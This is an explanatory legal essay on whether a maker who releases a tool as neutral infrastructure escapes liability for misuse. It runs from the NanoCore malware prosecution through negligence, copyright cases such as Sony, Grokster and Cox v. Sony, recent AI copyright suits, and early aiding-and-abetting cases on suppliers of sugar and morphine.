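# Does releasing a capability as neutral infrastructure shift legal responsibility for its misuse?

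## What is a neutral tool, and what forms of legal responsibility can attach to its maker?

Neutral infrastructure is a general-purpose tool or service that its maker offers to anyone, without choosing or directing each use. Builders of file-sharing programs, cryptocurrency protocols and downloadable AI models have described their work this way, usually to argue that the user alone should be responsible for any misuse. American law has no general rule on whether to accept this argument. Judges and legislatures developed several grounds for liability in different fields and for different reasons, and a maker who is not liable on one ground may still be liable on another.

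Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and sold it on Hackforums, an online forum full of would-be hackers. Strangers used it to steal passwords and emails and to switch on their victims' webcams. Federal prosecutors charged Huddleston with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting the break-ins. In July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting, and a judge later sentenced him to 33 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*.

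### Design, state of mind and control

When a maker calls a tool neutral, they may mean what the tool was for, what they knew or wanted, or whether they could still do anything once the tool was released. People often switch between these meanings, but in Huddleston's case they are quite easy to separate.

The first consideration is the tool's design. Programs that operate a distant computer have many legitimate uses, and Huddleston complained that criminals had abused commercial ones such as TeamViewer for years without the FBI raiding any company's headquarters. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2017) that he did not read the government's complaint as making the sale of such a tool illegal in itself. A tool has substantial lawful use if it has a significant legitimate use, whatever else people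 do with it. In copyright cases, lawyers call the equivalent property "substantial noninfringing use".

The main issue in the prosecution was Huddleston's state of mind. He sold to hackers on a forum, and he also supplied a second program, Net Seal, which another developer, Zachary Shames, used to sell software that secretly records keystrokes. Huddleston said he scolded customers who broke the law. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, told Krebs on Security that scolding them while selling on that forum was at best the conduct of "the most naive software developer on the Earth". Huddleston settled the issue when he admitted in his guilty plea that he intended his products for malicious use. Without that admission, the degree of his knowledge and intent would have been a harder question. Every telephone company knows that some of its customers are fraudsters, but this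 is different from knowing that a particular customer is defrauding a particular person, and both are different from wanting the fraud to succeed.

Control is the least clear of the three. Net Seal checked licences, so Huddleston could cut off paying customers, and he reportedly cut off some who boasted of crimes. He offered this as proof of good faith, but Nixon thought the licence checks were mainly there to protect the payments. The cutoffs also suggest that he could have stopped more misuse than he did, at least until pirated copies spread beyond his reach and he sold both programs.

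An open-weight model, meaning an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, is at the far end of this scale. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use and suspend accounts, while a developer who posts the weights can do neither and cannot take them back. But the developer chooses to give up that control, so even if it could not have stopped the misuse when the harm occurred, whether the release was reasonable may still be an open question.

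### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is responsibility for a wrong that a person commits themselves. The stranger who used NanoCore to watch someone through a webcam is directly liable, whether or not anyone else did anything wrong. The required state of mind depends on the wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) contrasts battery, which requires intentional contact, with a careless driver's collision, which requires no intent. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) Toolmakers can be directly liable too, without any theory that they helped someone else. The author of Blackshades, another remote-access program sold on the same forum, built in a back door and used it to take over machines running the software.

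Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong someone else committed. Its forms differ mainly in what connects the maker to that wrong.

Vicarious liability rests on a relationship. *Vicarious Liability* (2014), a teaching outline from the UNC School of Government, lists employers and employees, principals and agents, and business partners, among others. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on company business, the employer is liable whatever its state of mind, even if it chose and trained the driver with great care. A stranger who downloads a program has no such relationship with its maker, so this form seldom fits a toolmaker. Copyright law has a looser version, which applies when the defendant could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. For example, a market owner who can eject a stallholder selling bootleg records, and who takes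 a cut of each sale, can be liable without knowing about the bootlegs. A maker who has no power over users after release will usually fall outside this version too.

Contributory infringement, also a copyright doctrine, makes a party liable for contributing to someone else's infringement. Its clearest form is inducement, which means actively encouraging others to use a tool unlawfully. For example, a company might advertise its program as a way to get new films for free, which is roughly why the file-sharing company Grokster lost its case in 2005. Someone must actually infringe, and the supplier must intend it. Knowing that customers infringe has not been enough since *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), the Supreme Court required either inducement or a service tailored to infringement.

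Aiding and abetting is a broader form of liability that covers knowingly and substantially helping another person commit a wrong. A typical example is a locksmith who cuts a key after hearing the burglar's plan. In federal criminal law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" an offence is punishable as if they had committed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014) traces this statute back to 1909. The helper must intend to further the crime, and someone must have committed it, though that person need not have been convicted. Civil suits, where the law allows them on this theory, usually require knowing and substantial help. A companion clause in the federal statute covers a person who willfully causes someone else to do the criminal act. Congress added it so that people could not escape liability by using an innocent go-between,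 so it is an exception to the requirement that the user be guilty.

### Carelessness, defects and missing permission

The remaining routes concern the maker's own conduct, and here the neutrality argument has much less to grip.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, as when a motorist looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the two were closely enough connected, which ordinarily means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. The defendant need not have intended any harm or even noticed the danger.

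A maker can be liable even if nobody else did wrong, but in misuse cases somebody usually has, and the dispute is over whether the user's crime breaks the chain of causation between the maker's conduct and the victim's harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that releases a powerful AI system without checking how criminals might use it or adding reasonable safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. According to the paper, the modern trend is to excuse the company only if it could not have foreseen the criminal's act. Not all courts follow this trend, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse.

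According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Pleading neutrality does not rule it out, because a developer can build a general-purpose tool, intend no harm, and still release it carelessly. Courts weigh the benefits of an activity against its risks, so the tool's lawful uses count in the developer's favor, but they are only one factor.

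Products liability is a set of special rules that make commercial sellers and distributors legally responsible for harm from defective products. If a soda bottle bursts in a customer's hand, the customer generally has to show that a commercial seller sold it, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. The customer never has to show that a third person did something wrong, and under strict rules doesn't have to show that the seller was careless either. In practice, some rules are strict and others are close to negligence, and they vary by state. They fit software badly. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A free download also may not involve a commercial sale or distribution.

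A separate rule imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts typically decline to apply it to manufacturers once the dangerous object has left their possession. So giving up control protects a maker under this rule, but the decision to give it up may be the basis of a victim's negligence claim.

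A licensing offence consists of running a regulated business without permission. A person who moves customers' money between states for a fee without a licence commits one even if every customer is sending wages home. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022) makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly conduct, control or own such a business. If the business lacks a required state licence, the defendant need not have known that the state required one. A software developer can still dispute whether writing or maintaining a program amounts to running a regulated business.

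Finally, some rules restrict the release itself. An export rule may require a company to get a permit before sending certain encryption software abroad. A company that sends the software without a permit violates the rule at that point, even if no one ever misuses the software. American agencies can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving fault, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. A government can also act after release by forbidding dealings with a tool, as the US Treasury did in 2022 with Tornado Cash, a mixer (a service or protocol that hides the link between the sender and recipient of cryptocurrency).

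### Shared responsibility

In law, holding a tool's user responsible for misuse mostly does not reduce the maker's responsibility, so "shifting" is a misleading word. Shames pleaded guilty to selling the keystroke recorder, and Huddleston's later conviction did not reduce the guilt of Shames or of the people who did the spying.

In civil cases, damages can be divided among wrongdoers, but the division may not help the maker much. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim the full damages. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives the example of a botched operation, where the surgeon, the anesthesiologist, the hospital and a nurse may each, if negligent, be liable for the patient's whole injury. Defendants often assume they will pay only their own percentage and learn otherwise late, according to *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, by the law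 firm Kennedys.

Suppose a jury puts a victim's loss at $1 million and assigns 90% of the fault to an intruder whom nobody can find and 10% to the developer of the intruder's software. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the victim the full $1 million and may try to recover $900,000 from the intruder. Under several-only liability, the developer owes $100,000. Many states have moved partly or entirely to several-only liability, so the amount the developer owes can depend heavily on where the victim sues. Victims look to the developer because it can be identified and may have money to pay them.

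Disclaimers protect developers less than many of them hope. Open-source licences routinely state that the software comes without any warranty and that the user bears the risk, which may bind the person who downloads it. But the duty to take reasonable care does not come from a contract. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That can include people who never agreed to the licence, such as the owner of a hacked computer.

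### Proof and precedent

The same conduct can lead to a civil suit, a prosecution or both, but the standards of proof differ. A civil plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. For toolmakers, the difference matters most in proving state of mind, where the evidence tends to be chat logs, advertisements and inferences from who the customers were. A jury might find it more likely than not that a developer knew what a buyer was doing, and still have enough doubt to acquit. Before Huddleston's guilty plea made a trial unnecessary, Rumold thought the government might struggle to convict such a sympathetic defendant.

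It also means the case settled nothing for other developers, because a guilty plea binds only the person who makes it. A precedent, by contrast, is a court's ruling on a point of law, and it binds lower courts when the same point comes up again, even if their judges have doubts about it. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit barred the government from prosecuting a Wisconsin man for possessing AI-generated sexual images of children because, as Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports, Supreme Court precedent allows the possession of obscene material at home. Two of the judges had concerns about where that precedent drew its lines, but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves", according to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged for Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*. The Justice Department had charged the man as a user of Stable Diffusion, an openly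 released image model, so the court had no reason to consider what legal responsibility the model's makers might have.

An analogy is weaker than binding precedent because a court can decline to borrow reasoning from another field, even when the situations look alike. Contributory copyright infringement developed through such borrowing. The copyright statute has no framework for it, so the Supreme Court has often drawn on the patent statute, as Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) describes. Most arguments about AI developers currently rest on analogies. *Cox* binds every American court that hears a claim of contributory copyright infringement, but a state court hearing a negligence claim over a misused AI model can find it persuasive or decide that a rule about copied songs has little to do with the case.

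## When is the maker of a copying tool liable for its users' infringement?

American courts have worked through the neutral-tool argument in most detail in copyright law. The Supreme Court has ruled on it three times under the current copyright statute, in 1984, 2005 and 2026, and between those rulings appeals courts decided several cases about file-sharing programs. For most of that time, lower courts used a test from a 1971 appeals court decision, *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management*, which made a party liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. In the early 2000s file-sharing companies tried to build products that fell outside that test, and in 2026 the Supreme Court abandoned most of it.

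### Sony and the video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because Betamax owners were taping television programs without permission. Sony won in the Supreme Court in January 1984 by five votes to four. The law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice O'Connor then had second thoughts. Americans had bought about 800,000 video recorders by the time of the trial and about 10 million by the time the justices first heard the case.

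Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law. A patent holder cannot sue the seller of an ordinary article of commerce merely because some buyers use it to infringe. Stevens extended this protection to sellers of copying equipment, which "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses" to qualify. He found two such uses for the Betamax. Some copyright owners, including the four major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, were happy for people to tape their programs. Stevens also held that taping a broadcast to watch later was fair use, even if the studio objected.

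Sony's dealings with its customers ended when they bought the machine. It could not see what they taped or stop them, so the Court did not have to decide what duties a maker who could do those things would have. Stevens also left the test unclear by wording it three different ways in three consecutive sentences, as Ochoa points out. A product that most people misuse might pass if it only has to be capable of lawful use, but fail if it must be widely used for legitimate purposes.

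### Napster and Aimster

Napster's software sent the names of the music files on each user's computer to a central index on Napster's servers. Other users searched the index, and when they clicked on a song, it travelled from one user's computer to the other's without passing through Napster's servers.

In 2001 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the record companies would probably win their case against Napster. The judges accepted that, under *Sony*, they could not presume that Napster knew of infringement just because people could use its software to infringe. But once a record company identified an infringing file, Napster could find it in its index and block it, so it was exposed to contributory liability if it learned of specific files and did nothing. It was also exposed to vicarious liability, because it could search the index and bar users who broke the rules,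 and it stood to profit from a growing audience. Napster could not comply with the injunction that followed, and it shut down.

John Deep, the founder of Aimster, built its file-sharing software on top of instant messaging. The software encrypted what users exchanged, so Deep argued that he could not know what they were copying. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2003. He treated the encryption as willful blindness, which courts generally count as knowledge. The Supreme Court later defined willful blindness, in a 2011 patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Posner recognized that encryption in general is useful for privacy, but other facts counted against Aimster. Its tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples of files to share, its paid service offered easy access to the most popular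 songs, and Deep produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the system lawfully.

Posner also suggested a stricter version of *Sony*. Even if a service has substantial lawful uses, he wrote, to escape liability for substantial infringement its provider must show that preventing or greatly reducing the infringement would have been disproportionately costly. The Supreme Court has never adopted this test, which would have made the maker's design choices an issue in every case.

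### Designing around the law

Grokster and StreamCast, the next companies to reach the Supreme Court, did not use a central index. Grokster's program stored lists of files on "supernodes", which were users' computers selected by the software. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, passed each search from one user's computer to the next. Users could have kept sharing files even if both companies had closed. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that *Sony* protected the companies, because the software had substantial lawful uses and they had no control over it after release.

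The law professor Tim Wu had explained this pattern the year before, in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003). People who dislike a law can lobby against it or break it, and Wu argued that programmers can also write software that the law does not reach. He compared them to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between what a law is meant to achieve and what it covers. Copyright had a large gap because its enforcement relied on intermediaries. Large-scale copying used to require a printing press, a record plant or a broadcasting station, so copyright owners could sue a few companies and mostly ignore the public. Napster removed the need for a record plant but still relied on a company to run a central index, which its successors tried to do without.

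Developers who decentralized file sharing after *Napster* gave up some search quality. A central index can answer a search quickly and completely, whereas a query passed between users' computers is slower and may miss files. An engineer who only wanted a good search tool would have had little reason to decentralize. But it is hard to infer a developer's motive from the design, because the finished program looks the same whether the developer wanted robustness, lower running costs, or a way to avoid liability under *Napster*.

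### Grokster and the evidence of intent

In *MGM v. Grokster*, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit in June 2005. Justice Souter wrote that *Sony* prevents courts from presuming that a distributor intends infringement because of a product's design or because the distributor knows some people misuse it, but does not require courts to ignore other evidence of that intent. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement if clear statements or other active steps show that object.

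This was an old idea. In 1911 the Court held a film company liable for selling an unauthorized film of *Ben-Hur* to distributors, because it had advertised the film for exactly the public showings that infringed. In *Grokster* the justices relied on three kinds of evidence:

- Both companies went after former Napster users. StreamCast prepared advertisements aimed at people who would need a new source of free music, and Grokster sent out a newsletter linking to articles about its software's ability to find popular copyrighted songs.
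- Neither company tried to develop filters or any other way to reduce infringement.
- Both made money by showing advertisements to active users, so their income rose with use, and most of the use was infringing.

The Court said that neither the absence of filters nor the advertising model could establish liability without other evidence of intent. It also treated StreamCast's draft advertisements as evidence of intent, whether or not the company ever ran them all. A maker's private emails and abandoned marketing plans can therefore count against it as much as its public statements.

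Six of the justices split three to three over whether *Sony* would have protected the companies without this evidence. An expert for the studios estimated that about 90% of the files available on the networks were infringing or probably infringing. Justice Ginsburg's group doubted that the companies had shown enough lawful use. Justice Breyer's group thought the remaining 10% was enough, since only about 9% of the taping in *Sony* had been of programs whose owners consented. The other three justices took no position, so the Court did not settle whether distributing the same software would have been lawful if the companies had not encouraged infringement.

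Grokster closed within months. Decentralization had protected the companies against claims based on knowledge and control, but they lost because of what they had said and planned. A cautious developer could conclude that it should give up control and watch what its staff wrote. This may have worked fairly well. In *The Cox Shock*, the law professor Guy Rub observes that lower courts afterwards confined inducement to especially egregious conduct and rarely found it unless a company had actively marketed its service to infringers.

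### Products that stay connected

In *Rewinding Sony* (2005), the law professor Randal Picker argued that courts were wrong to judge a product by what it could do on the day of sale. A Betamax was finished when it left the factory, but the maker of internet-connected software can see how people use it, update it and switch off features. The day-of-sale test excuses that maker even if it might easily remove a harmful use a year later. Picker proposed a duty of ongoing design, which would require makers who stay connected to their products to keep improving them to reduce infringement.

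Such a duty would have placed a heavy burden on Napster and none on Sony, which seems right in both cases. But it would also give developers a reason to ship programs that never connect back to them, since only makers with an update channel would have to fix their products. A court could respond by requiring developers to justify that design choice, which is close to what Posner did with Aimster's encryption. *Grokster* did not require such a justification. The Court considered the failure to build filters only as supporting evidence of intent.

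BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, went further than Grokster by splitting the work of file sharing among unrelated people. Cohen published a general method for moving large files, other programmers wrote software that used it, and separate websites listed the available files. No single participant did everything that Napster had done. Copyright owners sued some of the websites and also turned to the internet service providers that carried the traffic.

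### The copyright safe harbor

In 1998, internet providers persuaded Congress to include a safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. It covers four activities: carrying data, storing temporary copies, hosting users' material, and linking or indexing. To qualify, every provider must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Hosts and search services must also remove infringing material promptly when a copyright owner notifies them, a procedure known as notice and takedown. This requirement doesn't apply to companies that only carry data, since they have no material to remove.

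Providers do not have to monitor their users, and courts have interpreted the other conditions to fit that rule. A host loses protection if it ignores specific infringing items it knows about, but not if it is only generally aware that its users infringe. Participation is also optional. A provider that fails the conditions loses the safe harbor, but a copyright owner still has to prove infringement.

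The safe harbor suits companies that run a service better than people who publish a program, because a developer with no network or servers does not clearly do any of the four activities it covers. Aimster tried to use the safe harbor and failed. Posner noted that Aimster had done nothing to discourage repeat infringers and that its encryption prevented it from identifying them.

### Cox v. Sony

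Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, a monitoring company working for Sony and other record labels sent it notices that particular accounts were sharing music illegally, mostly over BitTorrent. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports at least 163,148 notices and 32 terminated subscribers. Cox's 13-step policy began with polite warnings and ended, in theory, with disconnection. Over the same two years, Cox disconnected hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. The labels said Cox also had an informal policy of immediately reactivating terminated accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

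An appeals court had already held in a separate case that Cox's policy was too weak for the safe harbor. A jury then found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. The award was so large because copyright owners can claim statutory damages for each work instead of proving what they lost, up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. The jury chose a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

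The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim in 2024 because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so earned the same whether or not a customer infringed. The court upheld the contributory claim because Cox, to avoid losing revenue, had kept serving particular customers it knew were repeat infringers. Only the contributory claim went to the Supreme Court.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, joined by six others, wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider "induced the infringement or the provided service is tailored to that infringement". A provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", as Grokster did. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially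 significant lawful use, which is the inverse of the *Sony* test. Thomas added that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient".

He applied this rule in a few paragraphs. The labels had no evidence that Cox promoted infringement, and Cox had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and some terminations. He added that internet access is "used for many purposes other than copyright infringement". He gave little reason for limiting liability to these two grounds, except that the copyright statute does not mention secondary liability and the Court was "loath to expand such liability beyond those precedents". Congress did write the same two grounds into the patent statute.

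Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other kinds of secondary liability, including aiding and abetting, and the majority had ruled them out "without any meaningful explanation". Drawing on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), she would have asked whether Cox meant to help its customers infringe. She accepted that a court can sometimes infer that intent when a defendant goes ahead despite being substantially certain of the result. But the labels had not shown that intent, because a notice identified a connection and Cox could not tell who was using it. The connection might belong to a family, a university dormitory or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers of its own.

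Sotomayor also objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Congress had offered providers protection in return for dealing with repeat infringers, but a provider that faces almost no liability without that protection has little reason to seek it. Thomas replied that the statute only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable. His reading of the text is hard to fault, but it does not answer her point about incentives. Hosts probably still have a reason to comply. Ochoa notes that they can face direct and vicarious claims, which do not depend on intent, and the safe harbor covers those too.

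*Cox* also changes how far the earlier cases apply to toolmakers. Ignoring a list of infringing files would no longer by itself make a company in Napster's position a contributory infringer, though the company could still be vicariously liable, a question the Court did not address. If knowledge is not enough, willful blindness should not be enough either, so a court today would give much less weight to Aimster's encryption and more to its tutorial.

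Ochoa thinks the majority missed the difference between a product and a service. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe but could not tell which ones, and it had no relationship with them after the sale, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with accounts it could identify and disconnect. Picker had drawn this distinction twenty years earlier, and the majority gave it no weight. Under *Cox*, a maker who keeps the power to stop misuse does not become a contributory infringer by declining to use it. This at least removes one reason to give up that power.

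Much of the scholarly reaction was hostile. The Stanford professor Paul Goldstein, in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)* (2026), called the decision "ill-considered" and thought it would serve neither copyright owners nor users. But *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends it for clarifying a confused body of lower-court law and giving future parties a workable standard. Predictability helps someone deciding whether to release a tool, and the old formula offered little of it. The decision hurts copyright owners, however, because they cannot realistically sue millions of individual users.

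### How lower courts have applied Cox

Plaintiffs dropped some claims against AI companies soon after *Cox*. The New York Times and other news publishers had argued that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to their users' infringement. The publishers agreed to drop that claim, and in August 2026 Judge Stein dismissed it permanently, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft. Music publishers suing Anthropic dropped their secondary claims, according to AI Musicpreneur, even the vicarious claims, a type *Cox* had not affected. In July a court dismissed a contributory claim against eBay, but the plaintiff had no lawyer, and Eric Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (2026),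 doubts that the claim would have got far before *Cox*.

Courts have allowed other claims to proceed. These rulings came early in the cases, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so they show which legal theories remain open but do not establish that anyone is liable.

Six days after *Cox*, a California court allowed a photographer to continue a suit alleging that Twitter, now X, had ignored the more than 100 takedown notices he had sent. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes from this that a company with an active compliance program is safer than one that does nothing. That is sensible advice, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings to show that the company had not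 encouraged infringement, and ignoring a notice is not active encouragement either.

The NVIDIA case is more useful for toolmakers. NVIDIA distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building and training language models. A group of authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a dataset containing about 197,000 pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that *Cox* protected it because the framework was a "general-purpose AI development platform with substantial legitimate uses". On 5 May 2026 Judge Tigar declined to dismiss the contributory claim. He looked at the scripts separately from the toolkit and wrote that the authors alleged the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*).

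So whether a tool has substantial lawful use can depend on how much of it the judge examines. Almost any large software package is lawful as a whole but could contain a component that is not. Tigar also held that the authors had adequately alleged inducement. NVIDIA objected that it had never advertised infringement, but he answered that advertising is only one way to induce it and that writing and distributing the download code could be another. He dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), they had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books. Giving up control still helps a toolmaker avoid vicarious liability, as it did for Grokster.

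Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. raised the issue of promotion in their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They alleged that the company's promotional material showed their characters and that it sponsored tutorials on producing clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park" (Offit Kurman, 2026). On 22 May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss either the direct or the secondary claims. If the studios prove these allegations, the case will closely resemble *Grokster*. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has asked another California judge to reject a similar contributory claim, arguing that the studios have found no clear and affirmative encouragement of infringement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios reply that *Cox* did not affect claims of intentional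 promotion.

In both suits, the studios also claim that the AI company itself infringes by training on their films or generating their characters. *Cox* offers no defense to that claim. Cox carried copies that other people had made, whereas an image generator produces the picture, so courts may decide that its operator did the copying. The publishers of many Eminem songs made both kinds of claim against Meta. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed every secondary claim but kept the claim that Meta itself had copied the songs into its music libraries.

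Rub predicts that more lower courts will work around *Cox* by reading inducement more broadly, stretching vicarious and direct liability, or treating Sotomayor's opinion as the law. The NVIDIA and Twitter rulings already fit parts of that prediction, but courts are dismissing claims that allege only that the defendant knew about the infringement. Defendants are also trying to use *Cox* outside copyright law, including Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, in his criminal case.

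### The Pirate Bay in Europe

European law can hold some of the same defendants liable on different grounds. In *Stichting Brein v. Ziggo* (2017), a Dutch anti-piracy group wanted two internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a website that indexed BitTorrent files, and the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether the site itself infringed copyright. It held that running the site could be a "communication to the public", an act reserved to the copyright owner. The works were on users' computers, but the operators indexed and categorized the files, removed faulty ones and provided the search engine. They also acted knowingly, since they had been open about wanting people to copy protected works.

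An American court would probably have found inducement on those facts, so the two systems differ more in reasoning than in outcome. The EU court treated the people who ran the index as infringers in their own right, partly because of what they knew. In 2021 it went further, in a case about YouTube and the file host Cyando, and held that a platform can infringe if it has specific knowledge of illegal content and fails to remove it promptly. An American host in that position can now argue that *Cox* protects it from contributory liability. Cox itself would probably have avoided damages in Europe too, because EU law protects companies that merely carry data, but a court there could have ordered it to block particular sites.

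## When does supplying a tool count as helping a wrongdoer?

Outside copyright, anyone seeking to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's wrong usually has to show that the supplier helped with it. Almost every seller literally helps some criminals, as a shop does when it sells gloves to a burglar. American courts therefore require more than help, and two early cases about what more is required involved sales of sugar and morphine.

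### Sugar and morphine

Federal prosecutors charged a group of illegal distillers near Utica, New York, and the dealers who had sold them sugar, yeast and cans. A jury convicted five of the suppliers of conspiracy, according to PastPaperHero's *United States v. Falcone*. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, but a person can aid and abet a crime without any agreement with the criminal.

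The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit threw out the suppliers' convictions. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller is not guilty merely for knowing that buyers will put lawful goods to unlawful use. The seller must "in some sense promote their venture himself, make it his own" and have a stake in its outcome. The Supreme Court agreed with the result in December 1940, but for a narrower reason. The evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew some customers were distilling illegally. It did not show that they knew of a conspiracy among the distillers, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing that it exists. The decision left open whether a supplier who knew of the conspiracy could be convicted.

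Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler, lost its case in 1943. Ten years earlier, it had begun supplying John Tate, a physician in a small South Carolina town. He ordered various medicines at first, but over time he came to buy almost nothing but morphine (Holley, *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*). Between late 1937 and early 1940, the company sent him 79,000 half-grain morphine tablets (PastPaperHero, *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*). A federal agent had told the company that an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying well over 150 times that amount.

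The company made an early version of the neutral-tool argument. When a narcotics agent visited in August 1936 to say that its drugs were reaching the illegal market, its officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers on official order forms and could not know what happened to the drugs afterwards.

The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that the jury could infer that the company knew Tate was selling illegally and intended to cooperate with him. Justice Rutledge distinguished *Falcone* partly by the goods. Anyone may sell sugar, and a large order for it means little, but the law restricted morphine because people misuse it, so a huge order was itself a warning. The company had also encouraged large orders with quantity discounts. Rutledge called this "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation", but added that not every knowing sale of a restricted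 drug would be a conspiracy.

Ordinary invoices can be as damaging as Grokster's newsletter if the sales pattern makes little sense for a lawful customer. In the Direct Sales case, no one produced a letter from the company saying it wanted Tate to break the law.

### Knowing about a particular buyer

Judges have disagreed about the seller who knows what a particular customer is planning and doesn't care. On Hand's view, a seller who charges the normal price and has no interest in the outcome has not joined the crime. Judge John Parker of the Fourth Circuit thought this was too lenient in *Backun v. United States*, also from 1940. He wrote that someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer wants it for a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that the buyer paid full price.

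The Supreme Court left this question open in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). In a footnote, it described a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and declined to say what would make the owner guilty of aiding and abetting. Parker's view seems closer to most people's idea of an accomplice, at least for serious crimes. But if it applied to every offence, a shopkeeper would have to refuse service to anyone who mentioned a plan to break the law.

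In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court held that a jury may infer a supplier's intent from knowledge of a customer's crime if the supplier has a stake in the crime (for example, by charging criminals more), if the goods have no legitimate use, or if the volume is grossly out of proportion to lawful demand. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but none of these conditions applied to him, so he won. The court added that knowledge alone might be enough if the customer's crime were a serious felony. New York has a lesser statutory offence, criminal facilitation, for people who provide the means for a crime while believing that they are probably helping someone who intends to commit one.

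### Twitter and the Islamic State

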